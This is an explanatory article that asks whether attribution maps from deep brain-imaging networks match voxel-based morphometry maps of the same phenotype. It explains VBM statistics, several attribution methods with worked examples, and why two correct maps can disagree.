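# Do attribution maps from deep brain-imaging models agree with voxel-wise statistical maps of the same phenotype?

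## How voxel-wise statistics locate a phenotype

Structural brain mapping uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of many people to find where brain anatomy varies with a phenotype, which is a trait or illness such as age, a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, or a protein deposit found at autopsy. Each scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels. Researchers have two main ways to map a phenotype from these scans. The older way is to make a statistical map by running the same test separately at every voxel and colouring in the voxels where anatomy and phenotype vary together. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the phenotype from the whole scan, then computed how much each voxel contributed to the network's output to produce an attribution map.

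Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, made both kinds of map for the same conditions. They had scans of people whose brains pathologists later examined, so they knew who had tau, a protein that forms tangles inside neurons in Alzheimer's disease. In their statistical map, tau was associated with tissue loss mainly in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, where tau first builds up. Two of the attribution methods they applied to their network also gave a strong signal there. But some of their attribution maps had strong signals in the brain stem, where shrinkage is not typical of early Alzheimer's disease, and many were much stronger on one side of the brain, although none of the conditions favours a side overall. Whether the match proves that the network learned the anatomy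 of the disease, or the mismatch proves that it learned something else, depends on what each map measures.

### From a scan to a map of grey matter

The standard statistical map of brain structure comes from voxel-based morphometry (VBM), which John Ashburner and Karl Friston set out in *Voxel-based morphometry* (2000). It starts from T1-weighted scans, the most common kind of structural MRI. In these, white matter (nerve fibres) is bright, grey matter (where the cell bodies of neurons lie) is darker, and fluid is darker still. VBM converts each scan into a map of the amount of grey matter at each position in a shared coordinate system. This conversion is needed because raw brightness varies with the scanner, and because the same grid position falls on different structures in different heads. *Voxel-Based Morphometry* (Kurth, Luders and Gaser, 2015) describes the usual steps.

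Software first corrects for unevenness in the scanner's magnetic field, which makes the same tissue brighter in one part of the image than in another, and then uses brightness to classify tissue as grey matter, white matter or fluid. Even a one-cubic-millimetre voxel contains a mixture if it lies on a boundary, so better algorithms estimate the fraction of each tissue. Many also use prior maps of where each tissue usually lies, which help if the person resembles the population used to build them but otherwise cause errors, as with children.

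Researchers then align each image to a template brain. A twelve-parameter linear step shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole image. A nonlinear step then moves, stretches or squeezes each small region by its own amount. The match is never perfect because people's brains fold differently, and some lack folds that others have.

If the software doubles the volume of a shrunken hippocampus to fit the template, the shrinkage disappears from the image. Most VBM studies therefore "modulate" the aligned map, using the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, to correct the amount of tissue at each voxel. Each voxel in the doubled hippocampus then counts for half, so the total equals the original volume.

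Finally, the software blurs each map with a Gaussian kernel, usually 4 to 16 mm wide at half its height. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 6 mm. Blurring brings the data closer to the normal distribution that the later tests assume, and it reduces the effect of any small misalignments that remain. It also makes the analysis most sensitive to effects about as wide as the kernel. Each voxel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a difference confined to one small structure can spread into the voxels beside it.

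### The test at one voxel

Take one voxel, $v$, and $N$ people. The general linear model for that voxel is

$$y_v = X b_v + e_v$$

Here $y_v$ is the list of $N$ grey-matter values at the voxel. The design matrix $X$ is a table with one row per person. One column holds the phenotype (for example, 1 for a patient and 0 for a control, or age in years), another is a constant, and the rest hold covariates such as sex and head size. The list $b_v$ has one coefficient per column, and $e_v$ is the part of $y_v$ that the model doesn't explain. Least squares gives the estimate $\hat b_v = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y_v$. With a patient/control column, the phenotype's coefficient is the average difference in grey matter between patients and controls with the same covariate values.

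Dividing that coefficient by its standard error gives the t-value:

$$t_v = \frac{c^\top \hat b_v}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_v^2 \; c^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} c}}$$

The vector $c$ selects the phenotype's column, and $\hat\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the residuals at that voxel. The manual for the imaging program BrainVoyager describes this procedure for scans of brain activity, and it applies here unchanged. Every voxel uses the same $X$ and $c$ but has its own coefficients, and therefore its own t and p. The t-values from all voxels form the statistical map.

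Researchers call this a mass-univariate analysis. "Univariate" refers to the single outcome in each test, though $X$ can have as many columns as the sample size supports. The equation for voxel $v$ does not include the grey matter at any other voxel.

### Correcting for a hundred thousand tests

A brain map can have 100,000 voxels. If the phenotype had no relation to anatomy, a threshold of p < 0.05 would still mark about 5,000 of them as significant, so analysts correct for the number of tests.

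Family-wise error correction limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, usually to 5%. Voxel-level correction does this by applying a high threshold to every voxel. Cluster-level correction starts with a looser threshold, commonly an uncorrected p < 0.001, and keeps only clusters of adjacent surviving voxels that are larger than chance would readily produce. Kurth and colleagues point out that cluster size can mislead on structural scans because some parts of the image are naturally smoother than others, so a large cluster can arise by chance in one region while a real effect forms only a small cluster in another. Threshold-free cluster enhancement avoids a fixed starting threshold. It scores each voxel by the strength of its effect and the support from surrounding voxels over a range of thresholds, then compares the scores with maps from many random permutations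 of the data.

False discovery rate correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass, so at q = 0.05 about one coloured voxel in twenty may be false on average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used it and found significant voxels for tau, for amyloid (the other main protein of Alzheimer's disease) and for amyloid deposits in blood vessels. They found none for the protein TDP-43 or for Lewy bodies, the protein clumps typical of Parkinson's disease, but this does not establish that the anatomy is normal in either case. They suggest that the effects on volume were weaker or the groups too small. Small numbers could plausibly explain the TDP-43 result, which came from 241 people, 76 of them positive. The Lewy body analysis had 512 people, 206 of them positive. That is about as many people as for tau, so a weak effect on volume seems likelier.

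### Pooling studies into a meta-analysis map

Single studies are noisy, and many published comparisons with attribution maps use a summary of the literature instead. The usual tool is activation likelihood estimation (ALE), which needs only the coordinates of the peaks that each study reported. Frahm, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis*, explain the procedure. The software replaces each peak with a three-dimensional Gaussian blob, because the true location is uncertain. The more people a study scanned, the narrower the blob. The blobs from study $i$ form a map $M_i(v)$, and the ALE value at a voxel combines the studies:

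$$\mathrm{ALE}(v) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - M_i(v)\bigr)$$

The value is high where several studies report peaks close together. To estimate how high it could get by chance, the software places the same number of peaks at random in the grey matter, recomputes the map, and records the highest value. It repeats this thousands of times and sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those maxima.

ALE therefore measures agreement about location, not the size of the effect, and a study that found nothing contributes no peaks. A few studies can also dominate the result. Frahm, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2023), in *ALE meta-analyses of voxel-based morphometry studies*, ran 365,000 simulated meta-analyses and found that VBM studies typically report few peaks (a median of four) from relatively large samples, which gives each study more influence on the clusters. They recommend including at least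 23 experiments, so that the most influential one accounts for less than half of an average cluster.

*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022) used a reference map that easily meets that standard. The map pools 77 VBM studies, with 1,699 patients and 2,118 controls. The patients include people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, so the map covers a broader group than people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. Wang and colleagues reduced it to a yes-or-no map, then compared it with attribution maps from a separate dataset, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). ADNI is a long-running study that shares scans and clinical data from older people with and without the disease.

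### What the map depends on besides biology

Sample size matters most. Suppose grey matter at some voxel correlates with the phenotype at r = 0.05. With no covariates, the t-value is

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{N-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

| People scanned | t | p (two-sided) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25% |
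| 40,000 | 10.0 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.25% |

The simplest family-wise correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 100,000 voxels p must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. The voxel is far from significant with 100 people, narrowly misses the threshold with 10,000 and easily passes it with 40,000, even though the underlying relationship is equally weak in each case. The table also understates the small study's uncertainty, because it assumes that the sample correlation is exactly 0.05. With 100 people it could easily be −0.1 or 0.2.

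Samples of 40,000 now exist. UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people across Great Britain, has scanned the brains of tens of thousands of them. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used it and two other large datasets to measure how strongly cortical thickness and functional connectivity correlate with cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. The median correlation was 0.01 in absolute size, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. With 25 people, a typical size for an imaging study, the 99% confidence interval was r ± 0.52, wide enough for two studies of the same question to reach opposite conclusions. Brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease is a much larger effect than these, and a few hundred scans can reveal it.

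Sample size also changes the apparent shape of an effect. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* includes a simulated brain slice in which activity in about 72% of voxels correlates with a trait, but only at 0.05 to 0.14. In a study of 30 people, a voxel needs an observed correlation of about 0.57 to reach p < 0.001. Only voxels whose correlations are greatly inflated by chance can pass that threshold, so a diffuse effect looks like a few isolated clusters. With 10,000 people, most of the slice would reach significance. Real maps from large samples show similarly widespread effects. *Alcohol consumption and MRI markers of brain structure and function*, an analysis of 25,378 UK Biobank participants, found that heavier drinking went with less grey matter in every lobe, the cerebellum and the brain stem. An attribution map will overlap with a statistical map of this kind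 almost wherever the network's attributions fall.

Covariates change what the map shows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put age, sex, education, head size, scanner strength, scanning site, a genetic risk factor, the time between scan and death, and clinical diagnosis into their model. With diagnosis in $X$, the tau map shows where people with tau differ from people without it who have the same diagnosis. Without diagnosis, the map would also include the general shrinkage of dementia, and would probably be larger. Neither choice is wrong, but a network given only the scan makes no such adjustment. In the data of Marek and colleagues, adjusting for social and demographic variables lowered the strongest 1% of correlations by 0.014 on average, which is noticeable because that group starts at 0.06.

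Misalignment can create differences between groups as well as blur them. If a disease enlarges the fluid-filled ventricles, and the alignment software makes the same mistake around them in every patient, voxels next to the ventricles will differ between patients and controls even if the grey matter there is intact. The statistician Fred Bookstein argued that researchers should not use VBM on imperfectly registered images. Ashburner and Friston, in *Why voxel-based morphometry should be used*, rejected much of his case but agreed that VBM findings can reflect systematic registration errors.

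The choice of processing pipeline can change voxel-based morphometry (VBM) results to a somewhat alarming degree. In *Choice of Voxel-based Morphometry processing pipeline drives variability*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) put the same scans of healthy people through four software pipelines. For regions with more grey matter in men than in women, one pipeline found nothing, and the other three agreed on only 10.98% of the voxels that any of them marked. For regions that shrink with age, all four agreed on only 0.002%. This last figure overstates the disagreement, because one pipeline was an outlier and two of the others shared more than half of all the marked voxels. Using the same template for every pipeline did not remove the differences, and excluding poorly processed scans removed only some of them. An attribution map that fails to match one VBM map might therefore match another from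 the same scans, and there seems to be little reason to expect a network to agree with VBM maps more closely than they agree with each other.

### What a significant voxel means

A significant voxel means that grey matter at that place varied with the phenotype across the sample, after adjusting for the covariates, by more than chance would readily produce. This association does not establish cause, because either drinking or something else about heavier drinkers may shrink the brain.

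A significant t-value also does not mean that the voxel is useful for prediction. If the phenotype in the table above were a diagnosis that half the people had, the best possible cut-off on that voxel would classify about 52% of them correctly, against 50% for a coin toss, even with a t-value of 10. Conversely, a voxel with no association of its own can improve a prediction when combined with others. The map also describes a population, so it does not show whether the disease has affected that location in any particular patient, as Konukoglu and Glocker (2018) note in *Reconstructing Subject-Specific Effect Maps*.

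### The network that predicts the phenotype

A three-dimensional convolutional network reverses the direction of the voxel-wise model by taking the whole scan as input and estimating the phenotype. Its first layer slides small filters across the scan, each a cube of perhaps 3 × 3 × 3 weights, and records how strongly each neighbourhood matches each filter. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones. Steps in between set negative values to zero and shrink the grid, so that deeper filters respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last layers combine everything into one number, such as a probability of Alzheimer's disease. The weights start as random values. During training, an optimiser compares the network's output with the true label, scan after scan, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Wang and colleagues trained their network on 322 ADNI scans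 at a time, ended training when performance on about 80 others stopped improving, and measured accuracy on roughly 100 more that were not used in training.

The network is trained on scans and labels, without a map of where the disease is. It can use any pattern that lowers the error, whether that pattern sits in one voxel or depends on a comparison between distant regions. Wang and colleagues still expected its attribution maps to overlap with VBM because they assumed that Alzheimer's disease affects only localised parts of the brain and that the network concentrates on a restricted set of relevant regions. VBM can test the first assumption, at least roughly, but testing the second requires a way to trace the network's output back to individual voxels.

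## How attribution maps are computed from a trained network

Once training ends, a network is a fixed function $f$ that turns a scan $x$ into a number $f(x)$, such as a score for Alzheimer's disease or a predicted age. An attribution method uses $f$ to give each voxel $v$ in one person's scan a score $A_v$, producing a map the same size as the scan. Depending on the method, the score may measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change at the voxel, or how much of the output the voxel accounts for. These two measures can give quite different maps when $f$ is nonlinear.

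### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel of a photograph by the gradient of the network's output. For a scan, the formula is

$$A_v = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_v}\right|$$

where $x_v$ is the intensity at voxel $v$. Software computes this by backpropagation, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the voxels. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. One backward pass gives the whole map. A high value means that a tiny change in brightness at that voxel would change the output a lot. The absolute value discards the direction of the change.

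Gradient maps often look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at one pixel could change sharply between two photographs that looked identical. Their remedy is to add random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$A_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x_v}$$

On photographs, noise of 10–20% of the intensity range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The noise pushes some intensities outside the range of real images, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these values. Brain scans seem especially prone to this because the air around the head is already at the bottom of the range.

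Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass to get sharper pictures. It applies to networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), the steps that set negative values to zero. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the value that entered it, $a$, was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks the returning signal $R$ if the signal itself is negative:

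$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}}>0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

Guided backpropagation can omit an input from the map even though the network uses it. For the score $\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$, with both inputs positive, the gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, but guided backpropagation gives 1 and 0. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, advise against the method because, in one test on photographs, its maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

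### Comparing the scan with a baseline

A gradient shows how the output would respond to a change, which is different from how much each input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose value after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone put in $100,000 and $1,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives these contributions:

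$$A_v = x_v\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_v}$$

Input times gradient is exact for a linear model, apart from any constant term, but it can fail if the network's response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1-\max(0,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input.

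Their solution, Integrated Gradients, chooses a baseline scan $x'$, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real scan, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$A_v = (x_v - x'_v)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_v}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output. The attributions from all voxels always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and users can check the total attribution against $f(x)-f(x')$.

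Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a few reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms. The formula still needs a baseline, and different baselines give different maps.

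DeepLift also compares the scan with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the gradient with the total change in output divided by the total change in input. If $z$ is the value entering the step for the scan, $z'$ the value for the baseline and $\sigma$ the function that the step applies, this ratio is

$$m = \frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(z')}{z-z'}$$

The software multiplies these ratios and the network's weights along each path from the output to a voxel, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by $x_v-x'_v$. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, except in networks that multiply internal signals together.

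### Dividing the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. The top unit starts with relevance $f(x)$ and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each of those divides its share in turn, until all the relevance reaches the voxels. If $a_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ above, the basic rule is

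$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The fractions for each unit $j$ add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance. Because of this conservation rule, the values in the finished map add up to $f(x)$.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs almost cancel. If two inputs contribute +6 and −5.9 to a unit with relevance 4, the denominator is only 0.1, so the inputs receive relevances of 240 and −236. Researchers have proposed several variants to control this. The table applies them to a unit with inputs of +6 and −2 and relevance 4, where $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ and a superscript + or − marks the positive or negative part.

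| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ given to input $i$ | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | $z_{ij}/\sum z_{i'j}$ | 6 and −2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | $z_{ij}/(\sum z_{i'j} \pm \varepsilon)$, with the sign of the sum | 5.85 and −1.95 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | $a_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)/\sum a_{i'}(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)$ | 5.45 and −1.45 |
| β-rule, β = 0 | $(1+\beta)z_{ij}^+/\sum z_{i'j}^+ - \beta z_{ij}^-/\sum z_{i'j}^-$ | 4 and 0 |
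| β-rule, β = 1 | same formula | 8 and −4 |

The ε-rule loses a little relevance, while the others conserve it. The choice of β determines whether the map shows evidence against the diagnosis. Researchers also mix rules. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) used the basic rule for the output layer and the γ-rule for the convolutional layers.

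Ancona and colleagues proved that, in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the same map as input times gradient. This holds if the denominator includes each unit's constant term and ε is negligibly small. Agreement between the two maps then doesn't independently confirm either one. Other versions of LRP are not equivalent to input times gradient, and their maps can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for every input, and LRP and DeepLift each gave different attributions for the two networks.

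### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) usually looks at the last convolutional layer rather than the voxels. That layer produces a set of activation maps $F_k$, each of which records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient over the map's $D$ positions and adds the weighted maps together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial F_k(d)}, \qquad G = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F_k\Bigr)$$

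It then enlarges $G$ to the size of the scan. The result shows roughly where the patterns that raised the output were. The maximum removes everything that lowered the output, so the map for a brain-age network shows only what made the brain look older.

*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies and found that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, were among the most common methods. Their main weakness is low resolution. If a scan has 160 × 192 × 160 voxels, each 1 mm wide, and the network halves the grid five times, the last layer has only 5 × 6 × 5 positions, each representing a cube 32 mm wide. The hippocampus is roughly 40 mm long and much narrower, so Grad-CAM could not separate it from its neighbours. Enlarging the Grad-CAM map makes it look smooth but adds no information. A VBM map can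 show much finer detail, even after blurring.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, voxel by voxel, by a guided backpropagation map. The result looks sharper, but all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation.

### Occlusion

Perturbation methods change the scan and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering part of a photograph with a grey square. For a patch $P$ of a scan, the attribution is

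$$A_P = f(x) - f(x_{P\to r})$$

where $x_{P\to r}$ is the scan with the patch replaced by a fill value $r$. Moving the patch across the scan builds up a map. Occlusion works with any model because it uses only the inputs and outputs, but it is slow, since every patch position needs another run. Covering the example scan above with separate patches 16 voxels wide would take 1,200 runs per person.

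Occlusion maps depend on the size of the hidden patch. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps of a photograph focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Hiding one patch at a time can also miss redundant information. Suppose a network computes $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, where the inputs measure damage to the left and right hippocampus and both equal 1. Hiding either side leaves the output at 1, so both get an attribution of 0, although hiding both would reduce the output to 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each side 0.5. Hiding one whole brain-atlas region at a time makes the patches match anatomy. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe this as the most common adaptation of occlusion to brain imaging.

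A scan with a blank cube in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output might change because the cube looks strange rather than because of the anatomy it hides. Munroe and colleagues describe the swap test, which reduces this problem by using real tissue. It copies one patch of a patient's scan at a time into the same place in a healthy person's scan, measures how the output changes, and averages the result over several healthy people. Another version searches for the smallest set of voxels to alter. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a study that used it to increase grey matter in patients' scans until the network classified them as healthy.

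### Several methods on one small function

Suppose a network receives only two numbers, the amount of fluid in a ventricle ($x_1$) and of grey matter in the hippocampus ($x_2$), and computes a disease score $f = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$. A patient has 3 units of fluid and 2 of grey matter, and scores 4. A second person has 1 and 3, and the average healthy control has 2 and 4, so both score 0. Each cell below gives the attribution for fluid, then for grey matter.

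| Method | Patient (3, 2) | Second person (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Input times gradient | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 4) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 4, −2 | 0, −2 |

According to the gradient, one more unit of fluid would raise the patient's score by 2, and one more unit of grey matter would lower it by 1. These values are the same for every patient with a positive score, however much fluid or grey matter they have. Input times gradient splits this patient's score of 4 into 6 from fluid and −2 from grey matter. Integrated Gradients gives the same split when the baseline is zero, because the gradient is constant along the path. Occlusion attributes only 4 to fluid, because removing the fluid cannot lower the score below 0.

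For the second person, all the gradient methods give an attribution of zero, but occluding the grey matter would give a score of 2. These numbers are all correct, so a voxel can rank high on one map and low on another for the same network and scan.

### Choosing a baseline for a brain scan

The patient's 2 units of grey matter get an attribution of −2 when the baseline is zero and +2 when the baseline is the average control, who has 4 units. This is because having 2 units lowers the score compared with having none but raises it compared with having 4. The comparison with controls is closer to what researchers want if they are trying to find where the disease has damaged the brain.

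Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, for object recognition in photographs, a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. Black isn't neutral in a T1-weighted brain scan, because it means air or fluid. On a VBM grey-matter map, zero means no grey matter, as would be seen with complete tissue loss. A network trained on brain scans has also never received an empty one, so its output for it may be arbitrary.

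Multiplying by intensity creates a related problem, because a voxel with a value of zero always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball correctly. The dark, enlarged ventricles common in dementia could go missing in the same way. If preprocessing subtracts the average intensity from the scan, zero represents a shade of grey instead of black and the ventricles have strongly negative values, so input times gradient can highlight them. The map can therefore change even if the network computes the same function of the original scan.

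An average scan is one alternative baseline. If a brain-age network predicts 70 for a person and 55 for the average scan, Integrated Gradients divides the 15-year difference among the voxels, whereas basic LRP divides all 70 years. But an average scan is blurry and unlike any real one. DeepLift SHAP avoids this problem by using many real scans as baselines and averaging the results. Thomas and colleagues used 50 baselines for DeepLift SHAP. For Integrated Gradients, they averaged the maps from an all-zero baseline and a dataset average. Zero was a more natural baseline for their maps of brain activity, where it means no measured response, than it would be for anatomical scans.

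The baseline can also build in some agreement with the statistical map. Take a linear network with weight $w_v$ at each voxel, and use the average control as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Averaged over all patients, the attribution is

$$\bar A_v = w_v\,(\bar x_v^{\,\text{patients}} - \bar x_v^{\,\text{controls}})$$

If the scans are grey-matter maps, the part in brackets is the group difference that VBM tests, before any adjustment for covariates. The attribution must be zero wherever the groups have the same average, however large the weight. Some of the overlap with VBM would therefore come from the scans rather than from what the network learned. A plain gradient map isn't multiplied by this difference, so its overlap with VBM is harder to attribute to the scans alone.

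### From individual maps to a group map

An attribution map describes one person's scan, so researchers usually average the maps of many people before comparing them with a statistical map, which describes a group. As in VBM, this requires alignment to a template. Researchers can align either the scans before the network receives them or the finished maps. They also have to choose whose maps to include. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that maps from correctly identified patients may look completely different from those of correctly identified healthy people, and that maps from training and test scans may also differ.

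Researchers can average attributions across patients with their signs or take absolute values first. Suppose one voxel has an attribution of +3 in half the patients and −3 in the other half, and another has +1 in everyone. The signed averages are 0 and 1, but the absolute averages are 3 and 1, so the ranking reverses. The signed average shows which voxels consistently push the output one way, while the absolute average shows how strongly each voxel affects the output regardless of direction.

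Taking absolute values also keeps noise from averaging out. If a voxel's attributions are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, their signed average over 100 people will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, but the average of their absolute values will be about 0.8, however many people there are. Signed maps, however, can lose signal when smoothed. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, so smoothing the map would cancel part of the signal at the lesions.

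Signs also mean different things in the two kinds of map. A negative value in a VBM map usually means that patients have less grey matter, but an Integrated Gradients map of the same patients can give that loss a positive value because the loss raises the disease score, as with the +2 in the table. A researcher who correlates the signed maps without accounting for this could find a negative correlation even though both maps highlight the same regions.

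Thomas and colleagues analysed their attribution maps with the same kind of general linear model they used for the brain data, rather than simply averaging them. They trained ten copies of each network and computed maps for people whose data they had not used in training. They combined the maps within each person, then tested across people whether the attribution at each voxel differed between one mental state and the others. The linear model also adjusted for the training run and for the total attribution in each map, which can vary with the network's certainty. The resulting Z-scores depend on how consistent an attribution is across people as well as on its size, so a small attribution that appears in everyone can score higher than a large one that varies.

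## Why two correct maps can disagree

A statistical map shows which voxels are associated with the phenotype, and an attribution map shows which voxels the network uses. Both maps can be correct and still highlight different voxels, because a network can use voxels that aren't associated with the phenotype and leave out voxels that are.

| Anatomy varies with the phenotype | Network uses the voxel | Example |
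|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A shrunken hippocampus that raises the disease score |
| Yes | No | A shrunken region that adds nothing to the information in the hippocampus |
| No | Yes | Healthy tissue that the network uses to correct for the brightness of the scan |
| No | No | Healthy tissue with no effect on the output |

### Association and use

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, gave both properties exact definitions. A voxel $X_i$ is associated with a phenotype $C$ if the two are statistically dependent. It is useful for prediction if it still carries information about $C$ when the predictor already has every other voxel:

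$$X_i \not\perp C \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_i \not\perp C \mid X_{\text{others}}$$

Removing a voxel that meets the second condition would raise the lowest error that any predictor could reach.

If a disease damages region 1, and that damage then makes region 2 shrink, both regions are associated with the disease. But region 2 adds nothing to a prediction based on the exact state of region 1, though with real, noisy measurements it would probably still help a little. If instead the disease affects only region 1, but region 1 also varies with region 2 for unrelated reasons, region 2 by itself carries no information about the disease. It still improves the prediction, because the predictor can use it to remove the unrelated variation from region 1. Weichwald and colleagues describe such a feature as providing "brain state context".

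Comparing the two kinds of model can therefore reveal something about causes. If researchers assign the condition at random, such as which picture a person sees in the scanner, every feature associated with the condition is an effect of it. If an associated feature adds nothing to the prediction, it must be an indirect effect, produced through other measured features. Nobody can assign Alzheimer's disease at random, so an association with it could also come from a shared cause. In either setting, a feature that improves prediction but is not associated with the condition provides context.

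These definitions concern the best possible predictor, but an attribution map describes one trained network, which may not use a helpful voxel or may rely on an unnecessary one. Perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled channels around small blood vessels, may be a feature that varies with age but that a brain-age network hardly uses.

### A voxel that cancels noise

Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the phenotype but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave an example with two measurements. Applied to a T1-weighted scan, let $s$ be +1 in patients and −1 in controls, and let $d$ be the overall brightness of the scan, which has nothing to do with the disease. A voxel in the hippocampus reflects both, and a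 voxel in healthy tissue reflects only brightness:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If $d$ is normally distributed with variance 1, the best cut-off on $x_1$ alone classifies 84% of people correctly, and $x_2$ alone does no better than chance. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so a linear model with weights $w = (1, -1)$ classifies everyone correctly. The two weights are equal in size, even though the disease affects only one of the voxels.

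A voxel-wise analysis can remove the same noise by including brightness as a covariate, but the covariate doesn't appear on the map.

Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern, which is based on the covariance between each voxel and the model's output $f = w^\top x$:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

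$\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the table of variances and covariances of the voxels. The denominator only rescales the map, so the pattern is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$. For the two voxels above,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights specify how to extract the signal from the voxels, and the pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each of them.

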